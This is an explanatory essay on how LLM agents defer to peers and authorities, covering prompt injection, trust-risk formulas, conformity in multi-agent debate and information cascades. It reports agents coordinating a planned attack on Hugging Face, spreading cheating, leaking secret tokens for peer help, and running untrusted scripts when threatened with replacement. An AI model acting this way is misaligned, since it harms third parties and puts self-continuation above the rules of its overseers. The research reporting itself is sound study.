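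The same model lets an agent take on a task directly, as a desire with a fixed strength and no conditions. Adding this desire doesn't change the agent's beliefs or require passing a trust threshold. da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi contrast their work with an earlier model by Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, in which an agent adopts a requested goal if the goal doesn't conflict with those it already has, and keeps it until the requester withdraws it. The driver treats a job from the dispatcher in roughly this way. But the earlier model would let any agent assign her jobs by asking, whereas a dispatcher is entitled to do so only because of the dispatcher's role.

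People let someone else decide what they will do either because they think that person knows better or because they have accepted an arrangement in which that person decides. Ambulance crews follow a dispatcher even when they know the roads better than she does, because crews who each followed their own judgment might all drive to the same accident. Armies and large software projects also depend on this kind of deference, because their members will never agree on everything and the work can't proceed until someone's decision is accepted as final.

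Knowledge alone doesn't put anyone in a position to set another agent's goals. Suppose a hydrologist who has never been wrong about a flood tells an ambulance driver that the short road will be under water in ten minutes. His record gives her an excellent reason to believe him. But whether she should take the long road also depends on her patient's condition, what the other crews are doing and who will answer for the result, and he may know nothing about these. If he tells her to take the long road anyway, she can treat this as advice about how to reach her own goal. Ignoring it might be foolish, but it wouldn't be disobedience. If he tells her to collect his piano, his knowledge of floods gives her no reason to do it. The same limit applies when Dorst and colleagues compare deference to a power of attorney, because their expert must act on the goals of the person who defers.

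Joseph Raz, whose argument about track records Zagzebski borrowed, tied authority more closely to knowledge. On his account, one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying that person's directives than by relying on their own judgment. The hydrologist might qualify on flooded roads, but his authority would extend only as far as the reasons the driver already has, which don't include the piano.

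She can tell which kind of deference she is showing by asking what she would do if she discovered a mistake. If she is following the hydrologist because he understands rivers, and then sees that the road is dry and the water is falling, she no longer has a reason to follow him. If the dispatcher has ordered her to take the long road, she should radio that the short one is dry but usually still take the long one, since the dispatcher may be keeping the short road clear for a fire engine. The dispatcher's authority also has limits, and it doesn't extend to ordering her to leave the patient by the roadside.

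People also make the opposite mistake and start to believe a plan is the best one because the person in charge chose it. The boss may well know more than they do, but the power to choose the plan is not itself evidence that the plan is good. An employee can carry out the plan and still tell the boss that another one looks better, but the boss loses that warning if the employee assumes the chosen plan is best.

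### Favours, trades and belonging

One agent can take up another's goal without anyone being in charge. When the driver helps her colleague out of kindness, she relies on his sincerity about what he wants. When she does the errand in exchange for a free Sunday, his goal is only a means to hers, and she trusts his performance, relying on him to turn up. When she does it because everyone at the station does, she may never ask what the errand is for. She would lose some standing in the group by refusing, even if the errand were pointless, so doubts about the errand have little effect on her.

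Groups of AI agents have done something similar. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents came into contact through a message board, and 700 of them took up a shared plan to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something for the others, which looks more like helping them than trading with them.

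How far the group changed its members' goals is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers had already begun. But they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have given them a justification for what they were already inclined to do. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, suggests that such agents may be forming tribes and not just swarms. The comparison is a useful description of how they act, but it doesn't establish that they have a need to belong. A model trained on human writing could reproduce a loyal group member's reasoning without having that need.

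Agents don't always go along with their peers. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind paper about 100 agents working on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and the cheating suddenly spread to others. Another group tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it.

### Reports and requests in the same text

In da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's model, beliefs and desires are separate sets, and a report can create a desire only through one of the agent's own rules. An LLM agent doesn't separate them this way. Its user's instructions, the documents it reads and the messages from its peers all reach the model as text. Suppose a peer writes to a coding agent: "The tests fail because the old settings file is still there. Delete it and run them again." The first sentence is a report and the second is a request, and believing the report doesn't by itself entitle the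 agent to delete the file. A request can also be worded as a statement of fact. An agent trying to finish a build may treat "The build can't continue until somebody posts the access key" as an order to post the key.

Developers label each part of the text by origin and train models to give more weight to instructions from developers and users. This trained tendency can fail in ways that a separate set of goals can't. In *SoK*, a survey of research on LLM agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) explain that systems that try to separate a user's real instructions from planted ones have this difficulty because language models handle instructions as data.

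The survey also argues that no filter could always tell whether an input will make an agent depart from its intended behaviour. The argument relies on the halting problem, the proven result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. An agent could be instructed to simulate a program and delete everything if and only if the program stops. A perfect filter would have to work out whether the program stops, so no such filter can exist. The argument is correct, but its practical importance is limited because a filter could still be right about most real agents, or err on the side of blocking too much. The proof also doesn't apply to an agent that can run for only a fixed number of steps.

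*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Sap and colleagues, describes agents that faced the problem in a live setting. The agents had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands, and twenty AI researchers interacted with them over two weeks, sometimes as adversaries. Each agent had one owner but received messages from many people, so the same sentence could be an instruction from one person and only a request from another.

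### Letting a trusted peer cause things

Shi and colleagues divide what an agent does into three stages. The agent forms beliefs, then an intention, and the system around it permits or refuses the action. They call the main weakness of current systems a "trust-authorization mismatch". The system usually fixes an agent's permissions when the agent logs in, but how much the agent can be trusted with them depends on what it has just read. For example, an agent with permission to read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links.

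Their mismatch is between an agent's trustworthiness and its own permissions, but a similar mismatch can arise between two agents. Suppose agent A can change a company's database and agent B can't. A has found that B is nearly always right about databases, so A makes whatever changes B suggests. B can now change the database through A, although nobody gave B permission. A's belief that B is competent has given B a power, much as if the ambulance driver had let the hydrologist assign her jobs because he was good at predicting floods.

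To close the gap, Shi and colleagues propose comparing trust with risk before each action:

(trust in the information × trust in the intended plan) / risk of the action ≥ threshold

Trust and risk both run from 0 to 1. An action's risk is the highest of three scores, which measure how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects could spread. Suppose A gives a trust of 0.9 to B's information and 0.9 to the plan based on it. Multiplying these gives 0.81, which is then divided by the risk. Looking up a public web page has a risk of 0.1, so the ratio is 8.1. Sending out a password has a risk of 0.9, so the ratio is only 0.9, below the threshold of 1.2 that the survey uses in an example. A can therefore believe B equally in both cases but act on B's information only in the first.

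That example concerns the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent reportedly caused WeChat and Alipay to freeze users' accounts in December 2025. The users had asked the agent to buy tickets in flash sales, and it tapped the screen faster than any person could. The instruction was legitimate and the goal harmless, so trust in the source was complete. Shi and colleagues give the rapid tapping a trust of 0.2 and arrive at a ratio of 0.2, which would have blocked it. With their other figures unchanged, tapping at human speed would have given a ratio of 1.0, which is also below the threshold of 1.2, so the example doesn't show that the formula would allow an ordinary purchase. At that threshold, no amount of trust is enough for an action with a risk above 0.83. That is too strict for shopping, but it may be right for passwords. Developers can also set fixed limits on what even a trusted agent may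 do.

### Help at a price

Udinmwen (2026), in *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, reports a study in which agents built on cheap coding models broke safety rules when other agents offered them help. They leaked secret tokens, strings of characters that work like passwords, to finish their stalled tasks.

An agent might give in because it wants to trade the token for help, because it goes along with the group, or because it mistakes its peers' request for an order. In each case, it puts the wishes of peers who have no authority over it above a rule from somebody who does. This can happen even if the agent believes nothing false. Its peers could be perfectly reliable about the help they offer, and checking their reports would not protect the token.

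Threats can have a similar effect. Udinmwen also reports that coding agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often when told that they would be replaced if they failed. Like the driver's deadline, the threat gave the agents more to lose by stopping to check, but it didn't make the scripts safer. The driver's deadline at least came from her patient's condition, but an agent that runs a dangerous script to avoid replacement puts other people's systems at risk for the sake of finishing its task.

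Pressure from peers may also build up over time. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a social network on which thousands of LLM agents interacted for a simulated month. Agents violated privacy more in longer social interactions than in single exchanges. A developer who sees an agent refuse a single request for a secret may therefore underestimate the risk that it will reveal one when working among other agents.

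## When the trusted source is wrong

Even an honest source with a good record is sometimes wrong. When team members read one another's answers, one member's mistake can lead others to abandon correct answers.

Suppose three AI agents have to work out how long a hospital's generator can run during a flood. The tank holds 1,200 litres and the generator burns 50 litres an hour, so the answer is 24 hours. Agents B and C get this right. Agent A reads the wrong line of the manual, takes the rate to be 40 litres an hour, and answers 30. The agents then compare answers:

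1. A reports that the generator burns 40 litres an hour, so the fuel will last 30 hours.
2. B assumes that A read the manual more carefully, and changes its answer to 30.
3. C sees that both of the others now say 30, and does the same.
4. The team plans the next delivery on this basis, and concludes that a tanker due in 28 hours will arrive in time.
5. The agents vote, and 30 hours wins by three votes to none.

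Anyone who sees only the vote will think three agents reached the same answer independently, although all three votes depend on one misreading. The original split, two to one in favor of 24 hours, would have been more useful. If A later corrects the fuel rate, the delivery plan will stay wrong unless somebody remembers it depended on that figure.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then in three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and excerpts from their reasoning. After one round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 40 to 95 per cent, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 pieces of code, and in 16 of these cases at least one model disagreed, which could have served as a warning. After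 the third round, the majority was wrong about 22, and all of those verdicts were unanimous. One model that had correctly found a bug gave up its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

These figures cover the 291 of 600 pieces of code for which all seven judges gave readable verdicts in every round. The judges tended to give unreadable verdicts on contested pieces, so the figures describe the easier cases.

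Dissent that survives a discussion is worth looking into. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies were still split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions after debating them, and the outvoted model was right in about a quarter of those cases. Picking the right answer in every split would have raised the team's accuracy from 74.3 to 84.3 per cent. Always siding with the dissenter would have lowered it, because the majority was right more often.

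### Abandonment and repair

Two rates describe what a discussion does to individual answers. The abandonment rate is the share of correct answers that agents give up after seeing their peers' answers. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that they replace with correct ones. Discussion increases the number of correct answers only if

repair rate × share wrong at the start > abandonment rate × share right at the start

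Suppose the abandonment rate is 10 per cent and the repair rate is 20 per cent. If 50 out of 100 agents start out right, 5 abandon their correct answers and 10 repair their wrong ones, which leaves 55 right. If 80 start out right, 8 abandon their answers and 4 repair theirs, which leaves 76. Gains and losses balance when the share of agents who start out right equals the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which here is two thirds. So discussion can harm a team that is mostly right even if its members are twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to abandon a correct one.

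*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) found that in ordinary debate on AIME, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, a correct agent was more likely to abandon its answer than a wrong agent was to correct one. At those rates, debate breaks even when fewer than half of the agents start out correct, and above that share it lowers accuracy. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a panel's answers with those of a single model on three datasets. Where the two differed, the panel was right 54, 50 and 30 per cent of the time, so a changed answer was hardly a sign of improvement.

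Even if agents often give up correct judgements when their peers disagree, accuracy suffers little if disagreements are rare. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, debated whether answers were correct. When the copies disagreed at first, wrong peers changed the correct agent's mind in 35 to 40 per cent of cases. But the copies usually agreed from the start, so accuracy fell only from 87.8 per cent for a single copy to 87.0 per cent after debate.

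The effect of one agent's change on the team's answer also depends on how the votes were split. If one of five agents abandons a correct answer that all five shared, the majority is still correct, but if only three had the correct answer, the same change can make the majority wrong. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) therefore counts changes in each team's majority answer. A collapse is a change from a correct majority to a wrong one, and a correction is the reverse.

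### Ten copies of the same model

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured both rates in teams of ten copies of one model. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. The most common final answer became the team's answer. In a comparison condition, the agents received the same request to revise but saw only their own previous answer.

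They used two sets of questions. GSM-Hard has arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard has multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The rates in the table are for the last round.

| Questions and model | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Team accuracy after debate | Team accuracy after revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
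| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Debate scored lower than revising alone in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used 2 to 3.5 times as much text.

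Ministral's rates on the arithmetic problems give a break-even point of about 13 per cent. A single Ministral agent solved about 25 per cent of these problems, so discussion lost more correct answers than it gained. By the last round, 14 per cent of the agents' answers were right. In 100 of 300 attempts, the team whose agents revised alone solved the problem and the debating team did not. In 56 of those 100, most of the debating agents had been right before they saw each other's answers.

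However, Ministral's agents don't seem to have been deferring to one another. They agreed less after debating than after revising alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that reading reasoning about unrelated problems also lowered Ministral's accuracy, from 48.3 to 31.3 per cent. The extra text probably made the model less accurate regardless of who wrote it or what it was about.

The study also reports a "modal sycophancy" rate of up to 85.5 per cent for these models. This rate can overstate deference because it counts every agent whose answer matches the most common answer among its peers, including agents that gave that answer all along. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-32B, the rate reached 95.4 per cent in a round in which no agent abandoned a correct answer.

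Mixing models gave inconsistent results. On the arithmetic problems, a debating team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 25 points below a team of only Qwen agents, while a team of Llama and Ministral agents reached 62 per cent, well above teams of either model alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran each mixed team only once.

### Agents that change their answers anyway

Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 6.9 per cent of its correct arithmetic answers after seeing its peers' answers and 6.2 per cent when it revised alone. Most of the changes made with peers would therefore have happened anyway, and the solo figure is needed to avoid attributing them to peer influence.

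Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, argue that much research on debate makes this mistake. They gave five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and studied 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. Each agent answered again in three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. Agents changed their answers in 37 per cent of cases when they reconsidered alone, 47 per cent when they saw their peers' answers, and 51 per cent when they also saw their peers' reasons.

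Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent keeps its answer when reconsidering alone but switches to a peer's answer after seeing what its peers chose. Of the 3,277 answers that agents kept when reconsidering alone, 29.3 per cent were switched to a peer's answer. Conformity is still substantial by this measure, but it accounts for only about two fifths of all the changes agents made after seeing their peers' answers.

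Even this figure may be somewhat too high. GPT-4o can give different answers to identical requests, and did so for 22 per cent of pairs on another set of questions. An agent that kept its answer once might therefore have changed it on a second try, with or without peers. The wording of the request also matters. Agents changed 16.7 per cent of their answers when told to reconsider and 8.8 per cent when told to answer again.

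Conformity in this sense isn't always harmful. Of the 960 cases, agents switched from a wrong answer to a correct one in 349, from a correct answer to a wrong one in 295, and from one wrong answer to another in 316. For a fairer comparison, Hao and colleagues looked at wrong agents that had at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. These agents adopted a correct answer 33 per cent of the time, while correct agents adopted a wrong one 24 per cent of the time. With reasons included, both figures rose by about 8 percentage points.

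Among the wrong agents that kept their answers when reconsidering alone, about half had no correct peer to learn from, and only 11 per cent faced a correct majority. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues chose the answers of an agent's four peers. The agent was right 6 per cent of the time when none of the peers was right, 14 per cent when one was, 61 per cent when two were, and 89 per cent when three were. A model's repair rate therefore varies with how many of its peers are right. It tends to be lowest where the team needs it most, on the questions that most agents get wrong.

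On the disputed questions, seeing peers' answers and reasons raised individual accuracy to 45.9 per cent, compared with 42.2 per cent for reconsidering alone. But the majority vote was right on 77.35 per cent of all 4,900 questions in both conditions. Discussion corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, and it used 57 per cent more text.

Shu ran a similar control with the seven code judges. Asking each judge to look again, without any information about the others, produced about 80 per cent of the rise in unanimity. When Shu showed the judges randomly generated verdicts instead, they changed their verdicts about as often, and about 90 per cent of the changes went towards the random majority. In this experiment, peers influenced which way a judge changed its verdict more than whether it changed at all. Peers can still make shared mistakes more common. *Who Convinced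 Whom?* (2026) tested three models in teams of three and found that debate led the whole team to agree on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reflection alone did.

### What makes an agent give way

Asking peers for reasons as well as answers can make a listener easier to mislead. Hao and colleagues tested this on 500 cases that they chose because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead in them. GPT-4o adopted a single peer's wrong answer in 64 per cent of cases when it saw only the answer, in 78 per cent when the answer came with text that sounded like reasoning but solved nothing, and in 87 per cent when it came with a plausible but wrong argument. Two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, were harder to mislead with the same material, but wrong arguments also raised their rates, from 20 to 37 per cent and from 23 to 54 per cent respectively. Reasons help a listener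 only if it can find the flaw in them, and in the generator example B would have had to open the manual to do that.

Models also respond to labels that have nothing to do with reliability. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models seven peers all giving the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched to that answer in 13.3 per cent of cases, or 6.7 per cent if they reasoned step by step first. In one version, the researchers told a model that it belonged to an arbitrary group, Group Blue. It then followed a wrong majority from Group Blue 16.4 per cent of the time and one from Group Green 4.2 per cent of the time. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of this difference.

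An agent that gives way may still have the information behind its old answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models to complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Getting from the church to Madrid requires the unstated step "Spain". Scripted peers then all gave another capital, such as Rome. Ni and Zou looked for the unstated step with a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. In three of four models, when agents had switched to the peers' answer, their original step ("Spain" in this example) still appeared in their internal activity more often than an unrelated control did.

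This suggests that some agents adopt their peers' answer without fully adopting the belief behind it. It doesn't show that they privately think the peers are wrong. Ni and Zou point out that a model can work out "Spain" afresh from the question while answering "Rome", and they also found traces of the step behind the peers' answer.

In Ni and Zou's experiment, deference also depended heavily on whether the model could see its own earlier answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave way on 8 per cent of questions when it could, and on 89 per cent when it couldn't. An agent that has lost track of its own conclusion has less to weigh against everyone else's.

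### One agent with bad information

In the experiments so far, agents made their own mistakes or read wrong answers that experimenters had scripted for their peers. An agent can also be wrong because it has read something false. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one, two or all three members of a team a short false passage relevant to the question. No agent was told to mislead the others. The teams used Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B, and answered questions about common sense, facts and morality.

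Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote among three agents that had read the same material but never talked. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others, whereas in a vote they outnumbered it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was often better, by up to 24 points. The break-even rule predicts this pattern, since a team has less to lose from discussion, and more to gain, when it is mostly wrong. Llama-3.3 was an exception on the common-sense questions, where debate never made up for the false passages.

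The misinformed agent had many more chances to change its peers' minds because it disagreed with 50 to 93 per cent of them, compared with 7 to 39 per cent for an agent that had read nothing false. When it did disagree, peers adopted its answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenter's.

### Who speaks last

The agents in these debates spoke in a fixed order, and the misinformed agent's place in it made a large difference. Peers who disagreed with it adopted its answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, and in 0 to 17 per cent when it spoke first. Part of this gap may come from how Becker and colleagues counted. Peers who still disagreed with the misinformed agent at the end of the round had probably already heard and rejected its answer if it spoke first, but had yet to respond to it if it spoke last.

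The last speaker has even more power if the team takes that speaker's final answer as its consensus. On the moral questions with one misinformed agent, teams that voted did better than teams that used this rule, mainly because the misinformed agent sometimes spoke last.

Speaking early can also be an advantage. *When Order Matters* (2026), a study of bias towards the first speaker, notes that later agents read each reply, so a different order leads to different arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), some models judged debates between a correct and an incorrect statement. In one condition, a Gemma model's accuracy rose from 77 to 95 per cent when the argument for the correct statement came first, and fell to 29 per cent when it came second. But Hao and colleagues found that the order of peers' answers made little difference to GPT-4o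 on one set of science questions. Order can matter a great deal, but which position has the advantage depends on the model and the task, so a developer can't assume that the most reliable agent should speak last.

### Newer models

Many of the highest rates come from small or older models. Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them from 2024, and Hao and colleagues' main results come from GPT-4o, also from 2024. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) found that stronger models change their answers less in debate. Among Shu's seven judges, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7 per cent of its verdicts after seeing those of its peers and Kimi-K2.6 changed 2.3 per cent, while GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed about a quarter. But larger models don't always give way less often. In Ni and Zou's main test, Qwen3.6-27B gave way on 39 per cent of questions, and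 the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B on 8 per cent.

Qian (2026), *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested the newest models in these debate experiments, including the GPT-5.6 family and Qwen3.8-27B. The models debated 50 opinion questions about politics and society. They switched options in only 4 to 5 per cent of turns and ended with their original option more than 90 per cent of the time. When Qian told them to be friendly or hostile in particular turns, they reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of friendly replies and 10 to 19 per cent of hostile ones, but their positions hardly moved. The agreement such agents report is therefore a poor guide to whether any of them has changed position.

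Opinion questions have no correct answers, so abandonment and repair rates can't be calculated from Qian's results. Models may also behave differently when a peer can point to an error. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, which changed only 2 to 6 per cent of its answers per round. Debate raised its score on MMLU-Hard from 86 to 90 per cent, compared with 87 for revising alone, but lowered its score on GSM-Hard from 73 to 72. With only 100 questions in each set, these differences are not strong evidence that debate helps or hurts.

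A model that rarely changes its answers will abandon few correct ones, but it may also fix few wrong ones. If the three agents planning for the flood had changed their answers this rarely, B and C would have kept their answer of 24 hours, and A would probably have kept believing that the fuel would last 30.

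## When many agents follow one another

Agents that debate can read one another's reasons, but an agent in a larger group often sees only what the others did, such as which road they took or which product they bought. Even when it is sensible for every agent to follow the others, nearly the whole group can make the wrong choice.

### How a cascade starts

Suppose one of the two roads to the hospital is flooded, and each is equally likely to be the flooded one. Ambulance crews reach the fork one at a time. Each crew has glimpsed the river, and what it saw points to the open road 70 per cent of the time, independently of what the other crews saw. A map shows which road every earlier crew took, but not what those crews saw or whether they got through.

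*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) works out what happens in such a queue when everybody reasons correctly. The first crew has only its own glimpse and acts on it, so everyone behind can tell what it saw. The second crew takes the same road if its own glimpse agrees with the first crew's choice. If not, the two glimpses cancel out, and the second crew tosses a coin.

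If the first two crews took different roads, their choices also cancel out, and the third crew is in the same position as the first was. If both took the short road, Bayes' rule gives a 75 per cent chance that the short road is open. If the third crew's own glimpse favours the long road, the chance falls to 57 per cent, so the crew should still take the short road.

The third crew would therefore take the short road whatever it had seen, so the fourth crew learns nothing from its choice. The fourth crew has the same two informative choices and its own glimpse to go on, so it also takes the short road, and so does every later crew. This is a cascade, a run of agents who each follow earlier choices and so add no information. The hundredth crew may see 99 ambulances on the short road, but it should still be only 75 per cent sure that the road is open.

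If each glimpse is right with probability p, the probabilities after two crews are:

- correct cascade: p(p + 1)/2, which is 0.595 when p is 0.7
- wrong cascade: (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, which is 0.195
- no cascade yet: p(1 − p), which is 0.21

For example, a correct cascade starts if both glimpses are right (0.49), or if only the first is right and the second crew follows the first after a coin toss (0.105). If no cascade has started, the process begins again with the next two crews. The chance that ten crews pass without a cascade is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 2,400. Nearly every queue therefore ends in a cascade, and about 25 per cent of cascades are wrong (0.195/(0.195 + 0.595)).

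The crews have more than enough information to avoid this. If 21 of them reported what they had seen and took the majority view, they would be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. With 101 crews, they would be wrong less than one time in 70,000.

The figure of 25 per cent depends partly on the assumption that undecided agents flip a coin. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), assumes instead that an undecided agent follows its own evidence. The second crew's choice then always reveals what it saw, and only 15.5 per cent of cascades are wrong. That error rate is still far higher than if the crews pooled their glimpses.

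### Who pays for following

Every crew in the queue chooses sensibly. A crew in a cascade is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if it trusted only its own glimpse. But the crews behind it are worse off, because they would have learned something if it had acted on what it saw.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, calls this harm a "herd externality" and illustrates it with 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone initially thinks restaurant A has a 51 per cent chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, which leaves the slight initial preference for A, so the second person goes to A too. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined tips make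 it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their places in the queue may all prefer a rule that stops the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

The road the agents choose depends on the order in which the evidence arrives, as well as on the evidence itself. If the first two glimpses favour the short road and the next two favour the long road, everyone takes the short road. If the same four glimpses arrive in reverse order, everyone takes the long one.

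Putting the best-informed crew first doesn't solve the problem. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that most of the queue can be better off if the first agent is slightly worse informed than the rest. Suppose everyone knows that the first crew's glimpses are right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent. The second crew should always follow the first, and every crew is right 71 per cent of the time. If the first crew's glimpses are right only 69 per cent of the time, the second crew should trust its own glimpse instead. The third crew then has two pieces of evidence from the crews ahead of it, and crews far back in the queue are right about 80 per cent of the time.

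A cascade forms because a crew's choice between two roads reveals little about what the crew saw. If every crew announced how likely it thought the short road was to be open, later crews could work out what it had seen, and the group would eventually find the open road. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues also describes groups that reach the truth even though members see only each other's choices, not their estimates. This happens if an agent occasionally gets evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier choices, such as seeing a car float across the road.

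### Why a cascade is easy to break

The evidence behind a cascade doesn't grow as more agents join it, so a little new public information can break it, even after a thousand crews have gone the same way.

Suppose the crews are all taking the short road when a radio station reports that it is flooded. The station is right only 65 per cent of the time, less often than any one crew's glimpse. Its report lowers the chance that the short road is open from 75 to 62 per cent. A crew whose own glimpse also favours the long road now puts that chance at 41 per cent and takes the long road, while a crew whose glimpse favours the short road still takes the short road. Because the crews are again acting on what they have seen, the crews behind them can learn from their choices.

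Even rare reports of this kind make a correct cascade much more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a queue of 1,000 agents would end up in the correct cascade if each agent's private evidence were right 75 per cent of the time and public reports were equally accurate. Without public reports, this happens 81 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 86 per cent with an average of one report per 1,000 agents, and to 98 per cent with an average of ten. But a vague report that comes out before anyone has chosen can make the early choices less informative and leave some agents worse off.

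They suggest that something like this happened in a village in New Mexico. The share of farmers growing a new hybrid corn, which yielded three times as much as the old kind, rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3 per cent, because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. The example fits the model only loosely, since the farmers could taste the corn themselves and didn't have to guess its quality from what their neighbours planted.

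Cascades are fragile only among agents who realise that followers' choices add no evidence. A crew that mistook nine matching choices for nine independent glimpses would be 99.95 per cent sure of the short road. The radio report and a contrary glimpse of its own would together lower this only to 99.8 per cent, so it would still take the short road.

### Counting the same evidence twice

That crew's mistake is double counting, which means treating reports that share an origin as independent evidence. It can happen with only two colleagues and doesn't require a queue.

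The driver in the earlier example gave the short road a 30 per cent chance of being safe. One report of "safe" from a colleague with a reliability of 0.9 raised her estimate to 79 per cent, and a second, independent report raised it to 97 per cent. But if the second colleague is only repeating what he heard from the first, his report adds no evidence, and she should stay at 79 per cent. If she moves to 97 per cent anyway, she puts the chance of a flood at 3 per cent when it is really 21 per cent.

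She often won't know whether he copied the first report. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that he did. If the report is true, he will agree with it 95 per cent of the time, because he either copies it or looks for himself and is right nine times in ten. If it is false, he will agree with it 55 per cent of the time. His agreement therefore multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and raises her confidence to 87 per cent. She would learn more if he disagreed, because she would know he had looked for himself, and the two reports would cancel out.

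Sources can also share an origin without copying each other. Two colleagues who read the same broken gauge will make the same mistake, even though both honestly report what they saw. The three agents who voted that the generator's fuel would last 30 hours all relied on the same reading of the manual, so their votes gave the planner only one piece of evidence.

### Averaging with the neighbours

Double counting is hard to avoid when agents talk repeatedly, because an agent's own opinion can come back to it through others. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of such a group in 1974. Each agent starts with a numerical estimate. In every round, it replaces its estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the agents it listens to, which may include itself. The weights measure how much it trusts each one and never change.

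Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, work through a case with three agents. One can think of them as river stations estimating the depth of the water on the road. Station A gives half its trust to B and half to C, B listens only to A, and C listens only to B. Suppose their initial estimates are 60, 90 and 30 centimetres:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
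| At the start | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| After one round | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| After two rounds | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| After three rounds | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| In the long run | 66 | 66 | 66 |

The stations eventually agree on 66 centimetres, although their initial estimates average 60. A's and B's initial estimates each have a weight of 0.4 in the final figure, and C's has a weight of 0.2. Golub and Jackson call these weights the agents' influence. An agent's influence is the sum of each listener's trust in it multiplied by that listener's own influence. For instance, B's influence is 0.5 × 0.4 from A plus 1 × 0.2 from C, or 0.4. An agent therefore becomes influential when influential agents trust it, whether or not it is accurate.

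Golub and Jackson then ask whether a very large group of this kind finds the truth. They assume that the initial estimates are right on average and that the agents' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the final estimate gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks towards zero. If one agent keeps a fixed share of the influence, that share of its initial error remains in the final estimate however large the group becomes.

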